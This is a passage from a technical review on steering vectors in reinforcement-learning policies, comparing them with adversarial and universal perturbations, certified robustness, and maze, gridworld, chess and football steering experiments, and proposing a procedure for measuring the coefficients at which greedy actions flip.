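In the example with a shortest distance of 2, a push of length 10 in the best direction is five times as long as necessary to change the action. If the layer has 256 units, a steering vector of the same length with a cosine of 1/16 lowers the margin by only 10 × 0.5 / 16 ≈ 0.31. The margin is still about 0.69, so the action stays the same.

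Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the factor of √d for linear classifiers and extend it to nonlinear ones whose boundaries are nearly flat. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, obtains the same factor for Gaussian noise, which changes each input number by an independent random amount. Fawzi and colleagues also show that the factor falls to √(d/m) when someone can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. An experimenter who can mix 16 unrelated vectors in any proportions in a 256-unit layer could therefore reach the boundary at about four times the shortest distance.

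Their estimates were accurate for several deep image classifiers. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* likewise reports that the decision boundary appears far from a typical image in most random cross-sections of the input space, even when it is close in some other direction.

Steering vectors, however, are not chosen at random. In language models, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found larger responses to contrastive directions than to random ones. Poupart and colleagues use policy gradients, which point in the direction that changes an action's probability fastest. Such vectors are probably better aligned with the shortest route to a different action than random ones are, but the cosine between the two directions still has to be measured.

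### One perturbation for every state

Attackers compute most adversarial perturbations separately for each input, but a universal perturbation is a single change that they add to every input. This makes it the kind most similar to a steering vector.

When only a linear output layer follows the steered activations, one steering direction can work in many states, because in every state with the same greedy action, the smallest change that makes action b outscore it is along w_b − w_top. When nonlinear layers follow, the direction of the smallest change can differ from state to state, so only experiments can show how well a single direction works.

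Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested universal perturbations on nine agents. They trained a DQN, a PPO and an A2C agent for each of the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Freeway. A2C, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly. They computed each perturbation from one recorded game, with full access to the network, and added it to every observation in new games. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

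One version, which had a separate pattern for each of the four frames in an observation, cut the return by more than half in every experiment once the limit reached 0.004. At 0.01, performance collapsed completely for every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway. Random noise within the same limits caused no significant drop. Tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up if they all shift the margin in the same direction, but random changes mostly cancel out.

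Reusing one perturbation was almost as damaging as computing a new one for every state. At a perturbation size of 0.01, the DQN agent's average return in Pong fell from 21 to −21 with either method. In Freeway, it fell from 34 to 2.1 with the reused perturbation and to 0 with new ones.

Tekgul and Marchal also attacked DQN agents that had been trained to keep their actions stable under small changes to the observation. In Pong, such an agent still scored a perfect 21 under a universal perturbation at a limit of 0.01, but −20.6 at 0.02. This drop would be consistent with the perturbation flipping few important actions at the first limit and many at the second. The return for a whole game isn't enough to tell how many actions flipped, though, because a few flips in critical states may be enough to lose. In Freeway, the score fell more gradually, from 30 at 0.01 to 29.4 at 0.02 and 21.1 at 0.05.

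The experiments included two simulated robots with continuous actions, for which the attacks became effective only at limits of about 0.2. These attacks targeted the agent's estimate of a state's value instead of its choice of action, and Tekgul and Marchal explain that lowering this estimate need not produce a bad action. The result therefore does not show that continuous actions are harder to disturb.

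A push that stays on for a whole run also changes which states the agent visits. Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Attack*, treat an agent under a constant perturbation δ as having a new policy,

π_δ(a | s) = π(a | s + δ),

which takes its own route through the environment. They studied PPO agents that had to reach a given point in simulated buildings. With a depth sensor, the agents succeeded in 92 per cent of runs in one collection of buildings. A perturbation computed from states on the unperturbed agent's routes lowered this to 44 per cent. One computed from the perturbed agent's routes, and from whether they reached the goal, lowered it to 5 per cent. In a smaller test set the two methods were about equally effective, with 48 and 49 per cent success.

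These comparisons did not include a random perturbation of equal size as a control, so they give little evidence about how much the effects depended on direction rather than size. They do suggest that a steering vector that works well on states from unsteered runs may have a different effect in the states it leads the agent to.

### Sensitive directions shared across states and games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) uses a perturbation computed from a single state, whereas universal perturbations normally draw on many. Korkmaz trained DoubleDQN agents on Atari games and, in a randomly chosen state of one game, computed the direction of a minimal perturbation that changes the agent's action. Korkmaz then scaled this direction to a fixed length and added it to every observation in a different run of the same game, or in another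 game with its own trained agent.

The chosen length was small enough that Gaussian noise of equal length did little harm. Korkmaz reports the impact on a scale where 0 is the agent's normal score and 1 is its score when it takes the worst action in every state. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Game | New direction in every state | One direction from the same game | One direction from another game | Gaussian noise |
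|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A direction from a single state was far more harmful than noise in all six games, and usually remained so when it came from a different game. The result depends on the method for computing the direction. The table shows the more consistent of two methods. With the other, a direction reused within the same game had an impact of only 0.12 in BankHeist and 0.02 in JamesBond, about the same as noise.

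In four of the games, the reused direction did more damage than directions tailored to each state, most clearly in JamesBond. There, the tailored directions led the agent to various wrong actions, while the reused direction kept pushing it towards action 12, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the constant push left the agent stuck in a state where almost any other action would have freed it, much like the mouse that bumps into the same wall forever.

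Korkmaz also counted which actions replaced the original ones. In CrazyClimber, 71 per cent of the changes were to a single action, compared with 38 per cent in BankHeist and 35 per cent in JamesBond. An even spread over the 17 alternatives in BankHeist would give each about 6 per cent. In RoadRunner, 28 per cent of the changes were to the two actions that move the player directly left.

Linear scores would produce such a pattern. Korkmaz shows this by taking the weight list w_b of one action as the direction. Adding ε w_b to the state raises the score of b by ε‖w_b‖². If the weight lists of different actions are not too similar, every other score rises by less than ρε‖w_b‖², where ρ is a constant below 1. Action b therefore gains at least (1 − ρ)ε‖w_b‖² on every rival. If no action leads b by more than M, then b is greedy in every state once

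ε ≥ M / ((1 − ρ)‖w_b‖²).

With M = 2, ρ = 0.2 and weights of length 1, this happens at an ε of at most 2.5. The direction is harmful if b is a bad choice in many of those states.

Korkmaz interprets the shifts towards one action as evidence of non-robust features, which are patterns in the images that help the agent choose well but that a tiny change can alter. The shifts alone are weak evidence for this, because nearly linear scores would also produce them. The transfer between games is harder to explain by near-linearity, since each game's agent had its own weights.

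Training for robustness did not remove the shared directions. Korkmaz computed directions from ordinary agents and applied them to agents trained to resist perturbations. In Pong, the impact was 1.0 with a direction from the same game and 0.66 with one from another game, compared with 0.02 for noise.

Simple changes to observations can harm a policy even when they aren't computed from it. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, made changes such as rotating observations a few degrees or shifting them one or two pixels. In JamesBond, the shift had an impact of 0.87 and a change in brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a computed perturbation. Some of these changes also harmed robustly trained agents more than ordinarily trained ones.

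Korkmaz matched the changes by how similar the images look rather than by plain distance, so these results do not contradict the √d rule. Shifting an image alters its pixels in a coordinated way, unlike independent noise. A contrastive steering vector also has structure, so random noise alone is not enough to predict whether it will work.

### From pixels to activations

These experiments changed the agent's observations, whereas steering changes its activations. If the boundaries between actions were flat, a typical random change would have to be longer than the shortest effective one by a factor equal to the square root of the number of dimensions. That factor is 168 for an Atari observation of four 84-by-84 frames, which contains 28,224 numbers, and 16 for a layer of 256 units. The difference between chosen and random directions could therefore be much smaller when steering such a layer.

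An input perturbation can also be applied to any agent that receives the same kind of observation. Korkmaz applied perturbation directions from one agent to others, and *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tests transfer between independently trained policies that imitate demonstrations. A steering vector is specific to one network, because a hidden unit usually has no counterpart at the same position in another network.

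An attacker searches for a direction in which a small change harms the agent, whereas someone steering chooses a contrast, such as cheese against no cheese, uses the resulting direction, and can raise α as far as they like. Results on adversarial perturbations therefore describe something close to the worst case. The shortest distance that flips the action is a lower limit for every vector, but it does not show how large a typical steering vector must be. At large coefficients, the later layers may also change the action scores nonlinearly in ways that do not appear with small perturbations.

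Finally, attack studies mostly measure lost return, not the number of flipped actions.

### Guaranteed distances

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the action, whatever its direction. Suppose no score can change by more than K per unit of distance. After a push of length r, each score has changed by at most Kr. By the half-gap rule, the greedy action is then safe as long as

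r < G / (2K),

where G is the gap between the two highest scores. With a gap of 0.5 and K = 0.1, the action cannot change within a radius of 2.5. If the certificate applies to the steered layer, dividing this radius by ‖v‖ gives a range of coefficients that must lie inside the dead zone.

For a linear output layer, the smallest D_b is the exact radius. For a deep network, a value of K that is valid everywhere is often so large that the guaranteed radius is too small to be useful. Policy smoothing avoids this problem by adding Gaussian noise to the observations and considering the agent's average behaviour over many random draws. A small change to the original observation barely changes the distribution of noisy observations, so the averages cannot change abruptly.

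Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, derive a radius of this kind for a single decision. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the highest and second-highest Q-values after averaging over the noise, let l and u be the lowest and highest possible values, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The radius is

(σ/2) [Φ⁻¹((Q₁ − l)/(u − l)) − Φ⁻¹((Q₂ − l)/(u − l))].

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a proportion p of the standard normal distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.25. If the values lie between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.2, averages of 0.6 and 0.5 give a radius of about 0.025. Lowering the second average to 0.4 doubles the radius to about 0.05.

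Wang and colleagues therefore designed their training method, CAMP, to widen the gap between the top two Q-values. Adding this aim directly to ordinary Q-learning led to overestimated values, so they use two networks. One learns Q-values in the usual way. The other learns to reproduce the first network's preferences among the actions, with a penalty whenever the gap between its top two scores is too small.

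Experiments in five environments compared CAMP with agents trained only on noisy observations. The main measure was the certified return, a guaranteed lower bound on the average return when the total perturbation over a run stays within a budget. It was estimated from 10,000 runs. In one version of CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1. Gains were also large in a driving simulator and smaller in three Atari games. Under actual attacks, CAMP agents did better in most tests.

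The budget covers the whole run, so a constant push uses it up quickly. Wang and colleagues measure the total as the square root of the sum of the squared push lengths. A push of length r at each of T steps therefore totals r√T, and a budget of 1 over 200 steps of CartPole allows a constant push of length at most about 0.07.

CAMP's certificates apply to changes in the observation. They don't automatically extend to a vector added to a hidden layer, because that vector can produce activations that no small change in the observation would. Wang and colleagues did not steer their agents, so it remains open whether CAMP also moves the flip points of a steering vector.

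Wang and colleagues recorded the smallest gap between the top two scores that each CartPole agent showed in 10,000 runs. They treat this minimum as the most important measure of worst-case robustness. It was 0 for every agent trained without CAMP, and usually above 0 but never more than about 0.0002 for agents trained with it.

The minimum gap between an agent's action scores is a poor guide to the effect of steering, because it does not show how many states a vector would flip. If the scores change continuously with the position of the pole, and the agent pushes left in some positions and right in others, the two scores must tie somewhere in between. An agent that passes close to such a tie will have a tiny minimum gap, even if its gaps are wide elsewhere.

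## What steering experiments on trained policies have measured

Work on steering reinforcement-learning policies began with the maze experiments of Mini and colleagues. They and later researchers mostly recorded action probabilities, routes or game events, and seldom whether the greedy action changed in a given state. Flip points therefore have to be inferred from other quantities.

### The maze-solving network

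Mini and colleagues used an existing network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. During its training with PPO, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top right corner of the maze. In the experiments the cheese could be anywhere, and the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner. These two routes part at the decision square. In 5,239 mazes with such a square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. It did so more often when the cheese was close to the decision square or to the corner, so the margin between the two routes probably varies a good deal from maze to maze.

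The agent has five actions, the four moves and doing nothing, but its network has 15 outputs because the same architecture also had to work for other games. As Mini and colleagues explain in a blog post, two of the moves have three outputs each, the other two have one each, and the remaining seven outputs all mean "do nothing". They add up the softmax probabilities of the outputs that stand for the same action. The greedy action, and therefore the location of a flip point, depends on whether one applies argmax before or after this addition. For example, if each of the seven "do nothing" outputs has a probability of 0.06 and the single output for a move has 0.30, argmax over the 15 outputs selects the move, although doing nothing is the most probable action, at 0.42.

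The combined score of an action is the logarithm of the sum of e^z over its outputs. Even if every z were linear in α, this score would curve upwards whenever the outputs had different gains.

### Two vectors that each worked in one direction

The steered layer is about halfway through the network. It has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels of 16 by 16, and each channel is a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues recorded a separate cheese vector for each maze.

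In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector (α = −1) substantially lowered the probability of the first step towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it (α = 1) had no effect.

The top-right vector worked the other way round. The experimenters built it by editing the maze so that a path led to the extreme top right corner, then subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. When they added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector in the same run, both effects appeared.

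Mini and colleagues also tried to optimise α for both vectors, but this made no appreciable difference. Turner, one of the group, gives more detail about the top-right vector in a single maze.

| α | Change in the mouse's behaviour |
|---|---|
| −1 | Practically none |
| 0.5 | Minor |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top right corner |
| 5 | In the right-most column, the mouse goes up instead of down |
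| 10 | Mostly none, but "up" becomes more likely in the right-most column |
| 20 | "Down" and "left" become much more likely at every square |

The effect grows between strengths of 0.5 and 1, stays nearly flat over a wide range above that, and then gives way to different behavior. This agrees with the remark that tuning made little difference, provided the tuning stayed within the flat range. Testing only one or two strengths can therefore mislead, since the vector would seem weak at 0.5 and would seem to repel the mouse from the corner at 20.

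At α = 20, the network may be approaching the limit derived earlier for ReLU networks, though steering still makes two directions more likely rather than one. The layers after the steered one are all convolutions, ReLU units, pooling, additions and linear layers, so at a large enough α the same output has the highest score at every square. That output depends on how the later layers respond to the vector alone, and it may not match the vector's effect at α = 1.

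Turner's table of strengths comes from pictures that show an arrow at each square. The arrow's horizontal component is the probability of "right" minus that of "left", and its vertical component is the probability of "up" minus that of "down". The arrows do not determine the greedy action, which is the most probable one. If the probabilities of doing nothing, going up and going down change from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the arrow reverses but the greedy action is still to do nothing. The pictures therefore don't show the strengths at which the greedy action changes, even for this one maze.

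As a control, Mini and colleagues added random numbers of about the same size as the entries of the cheese vector. The mouse's behaviour became partly incoherent, so subtracting the cheese vector has a more specific effect than just disturbing the network. Random directions usually have weak effects, but this random vector may have been much longer than the cheese vector. In a convolutional network, the cheese affects only nearby activations at this depth, so many entries of the cheese vector could be close to zero, whereas the random numbers changed activations across the whole map.

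### Why only one direction?

A dead zone caused by argmax cannot explain the one-sided effects, because Mini and colleagues measured probabilities, which change with the scores even inside a dead zone. Three other explanations are possible.

The probabilities may already have been near their limit. If the mouse steps towards the cheese with a probability of 0.95, lowering the log-odds by 2 reduces this to 0.72, but raising them by 2 only increases it to 0.99. That increase is almost invisible on a plot of probabilities, even though the push is equally strong in both directions. This effect must account for part of the asymmetry in mazes where the mouse nearly always goes to the cheese. It can hardly account for all of the asymmetry, because the mouse failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes with a decision square, and at many of those squares the probability must have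 had room to rise. Plotting log-odds instead of probabilities would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

Another possibility is saturation in the hidden layers. A single ReLU unit does not level off as its input grows, but two of them can combine to do so. Let x be a signal that is 3 when cheese is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose that a later layer computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 3).

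With cheese in the maze, the result is 3. Subtracting the cheese vector lowers both x and the result to 0. Adding the vector raises x to 6, but the result stays at 3. For the top-right vector, one unit is enough. If the unit's input is −1 in the original maze and the vector adds 3, its output rises from 0 to 2. Subtracting the vector lowers the input to −4, and the output stays at 0. Comparing later activations with and without steering could confirm or rule out this explanation.

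Mini and colleagues favour the explanation that the cheese vector encodes the information "there is cheese at this place". Subtracting the vector removes this information, while adding it repeats information the network already has. Several observations support this explanation. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another maze when the cheese was at the same place or within about two squares of it, but usually not when it was farther away. In two of their example mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture, but in a third it did not, so the description is only approximate.

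This account is incomplete on its own. If the later layers responded in proportion to the signal, doubling it would attract the mouse more strongly. Repeating the information can have no effect only if those layers saturate, meaning they treat a strong signal much like a normal one, or if the probabilities are already near their maximum. The accounts of what the vector encodes and of saturation therefore support each other.

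The same reasoning applies to the top-right vector, though with less evidence. The original maze has no open path to the extreme corner, so subtracting the vector would remove a signal that is already missing. Turner writes that he does not know why subtraction fails.

Cheese vectors are not always one-sided. Turner tried the method on related networks, each trained with the cheese in a top-right block of a different size. Subtracting the vector worked in nearly all the networks that ever went out of their way for cheese. In the network trained with a 6-by-6 block, adding the vector also increased cheese-seeking in the maze he tested, although it had failed to do so in the same maze with the 5-by-5 network. The two networks have the same architecture, so the difference must come from their learned weights.

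### Replacing activations instead of adding a vector

Mini and colleagues found by eye that eleven of the 128 channels at the steered layer track the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced these channels' activations with those from a different maze, ran the rest of the network as usual, and checked whether the most probable action at the decision square had changed.

Over 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the action changed in 11 per cent. The position of the cheese therefore accounts for much of what these channels contribute. The changes with the cheese in the same place could mean that the channels also carry other information, or that the margin between actions at some decision squares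 is so narrow that almost any disturbance changes the action.

This experiment is unusually relevant to flip points because it counted changes of the greedy action directly. But it used no coefficient, only one full-strength replacement per maze, so the result shows how often the action flipped but not how large a push would flip it.

An average over all squares can hide such flips. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured the policy change at every square the mouse can occupy, using the same formula as Schaul and colleagues. The average change was 1.26 per cent with activations from randomly chosen mazes and 0.88 per cent with activations from mazes with cheese at the same place. For eleven other channels, the corresponding averages were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. These figures are all far below the 40 per cent reported for decision squares. Corridor squares dominate the average because they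 make up most of a maze, and the position of the cheese may make little difference to the next move there.

The group also redirected the mouse by setting just one of the 32,768 activations, in a channel that tracks the cheese, to +5.5. They had tuned this value by hand on one maze. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked reliably only for some targets, and was less likely to work the further the target lay from the usual route to the top right corner.

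Mini and colleagues measured success as the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to each target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 over all targets when they edited one channel, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, each with a smaller value of +1.0. Placing real cheese on the target worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

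These values are not probabilities of reaching the target. If a mouse that samples its actions takes the right step with a probability of 0.647 at each of 20 squares, it follows the direct path about once in 6,000 runs, although it may still arrive after some detours. With argmax, the same mouse would follow the path every time, because a probability above one half makes the right step the greedy action. Argmax can therefore turn moderate steering into complete success, but it can also make the mouse miss its target if a wrong action remains the most probable at just one junction. This may partly explain why distant targets are difficult, since steering the mouse off its usual route requires overcoming the policy's own preference, by a different margin at each junction.

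### An agent with several targets

A later experiment came closer to a sweep. The researchers used PPO to train a smaller convolutional network on Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. They tested it in a cross-shaped maze with one of these objects in each arm and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them.

They then added the same number to every activation in one layer. This is the same as adding a steering vector whose entries are all 1, multiplied by that number.

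| Steered layer | α | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late convolutional layer | 0 | Blue key in 93 per cent of runs |
| Late convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key in 94 per cent |
| Late convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key in 52 per cent |
| Earlier convolutional layer | +0.3 | Red key in 75 per cent |
| Earlier convolutional layer | +0.4 | Gem in 12 per cent |

The agent still navigated the maze at most of these strengths, but it went to a different object. The useful coefficients differed more than tenfold between the two layers. For the red key, the coefficient had to be negative in one layer and positive in the other.

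The researchers found a partial explanation in the activations of unsteered runs. In one channel of the late layer, the mean activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a run to −0.8 after the agent had collected everything. Adding a positive number makes the activations resemble those of a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This would explain why the agent switches to the green key, but the researchers are unsure why a negative number sends it to the red key.

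The agent makes its main choice at the centre of the cross, so the share of runs that end at each object roughly measures how often that choice changed. But the experimenters varied the objects' positions between runs, so each share combines many states. A gradual change in the shares could therefore hide abrupt flips in individual states.

### A contrast that vanishes at the fork

A vector can also fail for a reason unrelated to thresholds, as Poupart and colleagues showed in their gridworld. The start is in the middle of the left side, the goal is in the middle of the right side, and a top and a bottom route connect them. The policy was trained only to reach the goal, and without steering it takes the top route in 43 per cent of runs.

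The two routes diverge at the start, where demonstrations of both produce identical activations. The difference between these activations is therefore zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by any coefficient.

Poupart and colleagues averaged the activations over all the steps of each route. Their contrastive vector was therefore not zero, but it came entirely from squares that the agent reaches after choosing a route. Such a vector has some margin slope at the start, but this method of construction does not ensure that the slope is large or has the right sign.

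Their own method, Policy Gradient Steering, uses the actions:

1. Collect a few runs and reward each one, here with +1 for the top route and −1 for the bottom route.
2. At every step, calculate the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action with respect to the activations. This is the direction that makes the action more likely fastest.
3. Multiply the gradient by the discounted reward that followed, minus a baseline such as the average.
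4. Average the results over all steps to obtain the steering vector.

The output layer's weights show why this works at the fork. For activations that feed directly into a linear output layer with softmax, the gradient in step 2 is

w_a − Σ_b π(b | s) w_b,

the chosen action's weights minus the average weights of all the actions, weighted by their probabilities. If only "up" and "down" matter and "up" has probability p, the gradient is (1 − p)(w_up − w_down) after the agent goes up and −p(w_up − w_down) after it goes down. Multiplying by +1 and −1 makes both of them point along w_up − w_down. That is the shortest route to the boundary between the two actions, the same direction that an attacker would choose. Poupart and colleagues steered both hidden layers and averaged over all squares, so their actual vector only approximates this direction.

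The comparison of the methods used 20 runs of the unsteered policy as data. The table gives the share of runs that took the requested route.

| Method | Top route requested | Bottom route requested |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
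| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 |

K-Steer trains a classifier on the activations and moves them along the classifier's gradient. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it is not a form of steering. With just one demonstration per route, the contrastive vector still had no useful effect, and Policy Gradient Steering produced the same shares as before.

A dead zone cannot explain the failures in the table. The agent sampled its actions, and at the start the logit for "up" was only about 0.25 below the logit for "down", so even a small push in the right direction would have changed how often the agent took each route. A poor choice of α is also a less likely explanation, because Poupart and colleagues selected each method's strength on separate validation runs.

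The zero-contrast argument doesn't affect the cheese vector, for which the two observations differ by the cheese itself.

### One strength, square by square

The table converts some of the gridworld probabilities discussed earlier into log-odds. These probabilities are for one selected steering strength and a vector that Poupart and colleagues built to favour the top route, using one demonstration of each route.

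| Square | Greedy action and main rival | Before | After | Rival's gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | down, up | 0.54, 0.42 | 0.19, 0.73 | 1.60 |
| Top right | down, up | 0.93, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.19 | 1.55 |
| Top left | right, up | 0.91, 0.08 | 0.90, 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Bottom right | up, down | 0.88, 0.07 | 0.89, 0.02 | −1.26 |

Steering shifted the policy toward "up" over "down" by almost the same amount at the start and in the top right corner. The greedy action changed only at the start, because "down" had led by 0.25 there, compared with 2.92 in the corner.

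In the top left corner the probabilities barely moved, because the two leading actions were "right" and "up" and the vector hardly changed the balance between them. The small change therefore does not show that the vector was weak there. In the bottom right corner, where "up" was already ahead of "down", its lead grew by 1.26. The vector shifted the balance between "up" and "down" by a similar amount on all three squares where they were the leading actions. This is roughly what a linear output layer would produce, since the slope for a given pair of actions is then the same in every state.

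The selected coefficient averaged 0.42. If log-odds change in proportion to α, a rough estimate is that the greedy action flips at α = 0.07 at the start, 0.8 in the top right corner and 8 in the top left corner. In the bottom right corner, "down" never becomes more likely than "up". The flip points for one vector would therefore differ by a factor of more than 100 in a gridworld of eight squares.

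A greedy agent could use this vector only at strengths between 0.07 and 0.8. Below that range, it would still take the bottom route. Above it, the agent would take the top route to the top right corner and then push upwards against the edge forever. An agent that samples its actions already shows a mild version of this problem at the selected strength. It pushes against the edge in the top right corner with a probability of 0.19 instead of 0.05, and its average path is slightly longer, at 4.51 steps instead of 4.36.

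These estimates are fragile for three reasons:

- The published probabilities have two decimals. In the top left corner, rounding alone could halve the estimated flip point or remove it altogether.
- Each steered probability is an average over five fitted vectors, each with its own coefficient, and the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.7, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, while their own log-odds average 1.10. The mean of 0.73 for "up" at the start doesn't even guarantee that all five vectors flipped the action.
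- The vectors acted on both hidden layers, so units could switch on or off as α increased, and the slopes would then change.

Sweeping the steering coefficient on each square would replace the estimates with measurements. No published study appears to have increased a steering vector's coefficient step by step in a reinforcement-learning policy and reported the value at which the greedy action flips in each state.

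### Chess

Poupart and colleagues also steered Maia, a family of chess networks trained to predict the moves of human players at a given level. This training uses imitation rather than rewards, but like the other policies, Maia chooses from a list of actions, with illegal moves masked. The researchers built one vector for each of three common tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic. A puzzle gave a reward of 1 for the correct move and 0 for any other. They set each vector's strength so that the steered policy's estimated KL divergence from the unsteered policy was 0.1.

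On new puzzles, each vector raised the log-probability of the correct move by 0.40 on average, which multiplies a typical probability by about 1.5. Applying all three vectors together raised it by 0.80, which multiplies the probability by about 2.2. For every tactic, the combination produced a larger increase than that tactic's own vector.

The vectors therefore didn't interfere with each other, but they may not be very specific either. For small pushes, KL divergence grows with the square of the push. Three identical vectors would give a divergence of about 0.9, nine times that of one vector, while three vectors with unrelated effects would give about 0.3. The measured value was 0.69, which suggests that the three vectors share a large effect, perhaps a general preference for tactical moves, and that combining them is partly the same as using a larger coefficient.

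The gain depended heavily on where in the network the vector was added. When Poupart and colleagues steered only the policy head, the last part of the network, the gain from single vectors fell to 0.09 and the gain from the combination was slightly negative. Steering only the first of the six main blocks gave gains of 0.42 for single vectors and 0.77 for the combination. This is probably because a vector added near the output favours much the same moves in every position, while the correct move differs from puzzle to puzzle. A vector has to pass through more nonlinear layers to favour different moves in different positions.

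These figures don't measure how often the top move changed. If the correct move's probability rises from 10 to 15 per cent while another move stays at 40, the gain is 0.41, but a player who always picks the top move plays as before. A much smaller gain can change the player's choice when two moves are nearly tied.

### Football

In a football simulator, Poupart and colleagues tried to increase passing by a team that rarely passes the ball. They compared several methods, all calibrated to a KL divergence of about 0.1. In the table, LoRA trains a compact adjustment to the weights, and ReFT trains one to the activations. The figures are averages per match.

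| Method | Attempted passes | Completed passes | Measured KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.8 | 6.0 | – |
| Random vector | 17.8 | 5.6 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 | 4.8 | 0.10 |
| ReFT | 26.0 | 16.0 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 56.4 | 32.0 | 0.11 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 64.0 | 29.8 | 0.12 |

The random vector changed the action probabilities about as much as the fitted one but did not change the number of completed passes. The effect on behaviour therefore depends on which actions gain probability and in which situations, not only on the size of the overall change in the policy. Completed passes varied widely between matches, with a standard deviation of 16 for Policy Gradient Steering, but the difference from the random vector is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

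How the method assigns credit made a similar difference. In another comparison, Poupart and colleagues changed only the discount factor γ used to build the vector. With γ = 0.25, the team completed 29.8 passes per match, compared with 7.4 without steering. It completed 8.8 with γ = 0 and 7.2 with γ = 1, at almost the same KL divergence. They treat this comparison as descriptive, and it showed no steady trend between the extremes.

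The method sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. One team already passed often, and a vector fitted to its own matches to increase passing instead reduced completed passes from 70.2 to 28.2 per match. The gradient describes the effect of a very small push in the situations that occurred during the recorded matches. A push large enough to be useful may flip actions that its estimate does not account for, and each flip changes which situations arise next. Errors in assigning credit among the players could also be a cause, and match totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

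## Measuring flip points and choosing a coefficient for many states

Flip points inferred from published probabilities are rough, but anyone who can run a policy's network can measure them directly. This requires only a set of states and many runs of the network on each, with no need for rewards.

### A measuring procedure

1. Choose the states and store exactly what the network receives in each. If the agent has a memory, store its contents too. In a maze this can cover everything: Mini and colleagues ran their network with the mouse on every free square. For a video game, a sample of recorded situations has to do.
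2. Run the network on each state with α = 0 and record every action score, not just the greedy action.
3. Repeat this for a fine grid of coefficients with both signs, for example from −20 to 20 in steps of 0.5.
4. On each side of zero, find the first coefficient at which the greedy action differs from the unsteered one, and note which action replaced it.
5. Repeat the sweep with random vectors of the same length as v.

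The recorded scores make step 4 more precise. If the margin is 0.4 at α = 2 and −0.1 at α = 2.5, linear interpolation puts the flip point at 2.4, and one more run can check this estimate. The sweep should continue past the first flip because nonlinear layers can bring the old action back, as they did in state C, the earlier example with two ReLU units.

Some states will not flip at any coefficient on the grid. The experimenter should record them as "beyond 20" rather than leave them out, because averaging only the states that flipped would make the policy look easier to steer than it is. If more than half the states flip, the median over all states can still be computed.

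The experimenter can use the same data to test the straight-line formula, which predicts each state's flip point by dividing the margin at α = 0 by the margin's slope over a small first step. If the predicted and measured flip points agree, two runs per state can replace a whole sweep.

Step 5 needs many random vectors because their effects vary a good deal. If v flips no more states than random vectors of the same length, its direction has no special connection with the choice of action. In a convolutional layer, many entries of v may be close to zero. Shuffling the entries of v then gives a fairer control, because the shuffled vector has the same length and the same number of small entries.

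In their football experiment, Poupart and colleagues matched the random vector to the fitted one by KL divergence rather than by length. Matching length tests whether v reaches the boundaries between actions sooner than other directions do, while matching KL divergence tests whether v changes more useful choices than another vector that alters the policy just as much.

### The share of states that have flipped

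To summarise many states, let F(α) be the share of states in which the greedy action at α differs from the unsteered one. For a greedy agent, this is Schaul and colleagues' measure of policy change. If no action flips back, F(α) is also the share of states whose flip point lies below α.

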